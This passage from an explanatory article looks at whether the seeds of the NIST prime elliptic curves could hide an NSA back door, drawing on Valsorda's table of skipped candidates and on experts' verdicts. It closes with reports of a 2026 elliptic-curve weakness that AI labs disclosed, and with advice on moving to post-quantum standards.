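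One recipe explains all ten seeds for prime curves, so the designer could not have chosen a different one to suit each curve. A sceptic could still object that the designer chose this recipe over others, such as one that used a different library function or filled the seed with whole outputs instead of single bytes. Bernstein and Lange made the same kind of objection about the wording of the supposed English sentence. But even a thousand possible recipes would add only 10 bits, bringing the total to 40. That is still far short of 70, and it brings the simpler method back to the class of 2²⁰⁹ weak curves.

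### The skipped candidates

Of the 21 candidates that Valsorda found acceptable under ANSI X9.62 and the extra limit on the length of the number of points, only ten became published seeds:

| Start of run | Curve size | Published candidates | Skipped candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 | 239 bits | 2,185; 2,320; 3,048 | 36; 1,562; 2,491; 2,682; 2,863 |
| 18 May 1997 | 192 bits | 139 (P-192); 5,228; 6,013 | 2,198; 5,405 |
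| 8 August 1997 | 521 bits | 1,136 (P-521) | None |
| 16 August 1997 | 256 bits | 1,842 (P-256) | 876 |
| 30 August 1997 | 384 bits | 2,688 (P-384) | None |
| 3 April 1998 | 224 bits | 7,026 (P-224) | 777; 1,485; 5,736 |

Valsorda considers the length rule "fairly clear", but has no good explanation for the 11 candidates that remain. He suggests the program may have used the same random number generator to test the curves. Each test would have moved the generator forward, so the program would never have generated some of the candidates in his list. He points out that the gaps are not regular, as one might expect if this had happened.

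Another problem with this explanation is that the tests would have had to use up numbers in multiples of 20, because every published seed starts a whole number of 20-byte blocks after the beginning of its run. Choosing a random 192-bit number one byte at a time, for instance, takes 24 calls and would have shifted all the later candidates off these block boundaries.

Valsorda's other suggestion is a bug that made one of the algorithms give the wrong answer half the time. This is plausible, because counting points on curves of this size was state-of-the-art work in 1997. The numbers also fit. If a faulty test had rejected each good curve with probability one half, the expected number of skipped candidates for ten published curves would be ten, and the actual number is 11. The longest streak of skips is three, which is also normal for coin tosses. However, an unknown rule that half of all curves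 satisfy would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the counts whether the cause was a bug or a rule.

Sabotage is a poor explanation for the skips. If the program kept weak curves and skipped only one or three strong ones, about half of all usable curves would be weak. An agency that could break half of all curves would hardly need to search for a seed, and it could also break about half of the random curves that other people generate. If weak curves were rare, a program that looked for them within a run would have skipped thousands or millions of usable candidates.

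Choosing among the acceptable candidates also adds very little freedom. Choosing between the first two for P-256 gives one bit, and choosing among the first four for P-224 gives two. P-192, P-384 and P-521 have no skipped candidates before them, so only their starting times could have been chosen. Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates more than covers these choices.

The NSA might instead have skipped curves because it thought they were weak. It has probably strengthened a standard in secret before. Koblitz and Menezes recall that the agency changed its original SHA hash function after two years without saying why, and that the new version, SHA-1, resisted an attack that outsiders found about a decade later. But a rule that rejected half of all curves to protect users would again imply that half of them had a weakness unknown to outsiders. A bug or a rule of convenience, like the length limit,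 is a much more likely explanation.

### How strong are the experts' verdicts?

According to Owen's summary, Anthropic says the discovery makes a back door "much less plausible". Valsorda writes that the findings "completely rule out" one technique, Bernstein and Lange's, and that 30 bits are not enough to target a small class of weak curves or to embed any NOBUS back door. Cook goes furthest, writing that Anthropic's researchers showed that the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor".

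Valsorda's claim holds for the technique he names. Cook's claim is too strong because the finding doesn't rule out a class of weak curves large enough to include one in every billion usable curves. The only argument against such a class is that someone outside the NSA would have found it by now. Anthropic's wording fits the evidence better.

Bernstein and Lange had been less willing to rely on that argument. In their 2024 survey, they called it "conceivable that there are further classes of weak curves" and recommended rejecting more curves than the known attacks require, as a precaution. They also quote NIST's 2019 statement that it knew of no vulnerabilities in its curves when implemented and used correctly. That statement is compatible with their concern, which was about unknown attacks.

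Bernstein and Lange also want curve designs to be "rigid", meaning the designer has almost no room for choice. A clock reading is less rigid than the digits of π, because the designer can choose when to press the key. Valsorda had already argued in 2023 that rigidity is overrated. Reasonable people disagree about which choice is best, and a dishonest designer can find a sensible-sounding argument for many choices.

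### What should users do?

In October, Anthropic told readers there was "no action to be taken". Valsorda went further and said he would now personally recommend the NIST curves over Bernstein's Curve25519.

His preference had more to do with improvements in software than with the seeds. Early programs for the NIST curves needed special cases for adding certain points, and programmers often got these wrong. In 2015, Renes, Costello and Batina published formulas that work for every pair of points. Newer signing methods also no longer rely solely on a fresh random number for each signature, since anyone who learns that number can compute the private key. Programmers can now use arithmetic code that has been mathematically proven correct. The NIST prime curves also have a prime number of points, while Curve25519 has eight times a prime, which complicates some protocols. Valsorda said the curves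 had been rehabilitated just as the world was about to replace them with post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

This advice was out of date within seven weeks. At the start of December 2026, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai (2026) quotes this passage in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, a collection of early reactions, along with a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

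The NSA did not say which systems it meant. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the recommended alternatives that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security engineer Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA had named P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more in earlier guidance, so it might have recommended them again without any new attack on smaller curves.

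Later reports supported Valsorda's suspicion that the problem lay in elliptic curves. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) describes a joint statement of 5 December in which Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI reproduced it in November. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew of it when it published its article about the seeds on 16 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), nobody has publicly identified the affected algorithm or established that attackers have used the weakness.

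If Valsorda is right about Curve25519, the new weakness does not depend on how the NSA chose its seeds, because Curve25519 has no NSA seed. An attack that works on all curves of this size would also give the agency no reason to look for a special one.

However, the news weakens Koblitz and Menezes's argument that outsiders would have found a large class of weak curves by now, because researchers studied elliptic curve cryptography for about 40 years before AI models found this weakness. The limit of 30 bits still holds.

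In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA knew about the weakness long before the AI companies did. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms and kept P-384, but it accepted 3,072-bit RSA, which has about the same estimated strength as P-256. It also advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much money on the switch. Wang adds that Alfred Menezes, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, suspects the same.

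Koblitz and Menezes had considered a similar possibility in that paper, that the NSA had a method whose number of steps was close to the cube root of the number of points on the curve, instead of the square root. Breaking P-256 would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but breaking P-384 would take 2¹²⁸. They also gave a more ordinary explanation, that P-256 might be broken within a few decades by existing methods or small improvements on them.

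Even if Wang is right about 2015, that would not show that the NSA knew of a weakness in 1997, when it generated most of the seeds. The NSA approved P-256 for classified communications in 2005, which suggests that it had not known of one.

Valsorda now advises moving as soon as possible to the post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. He thinks P-384 and RSA might be acceptable in the meantime. The threat from quantum computers is therefore a good reason to replace P-256 quickly, but it also applies to Curve25519 and is unrelated to the NSA's seeds or the skipped candidates.
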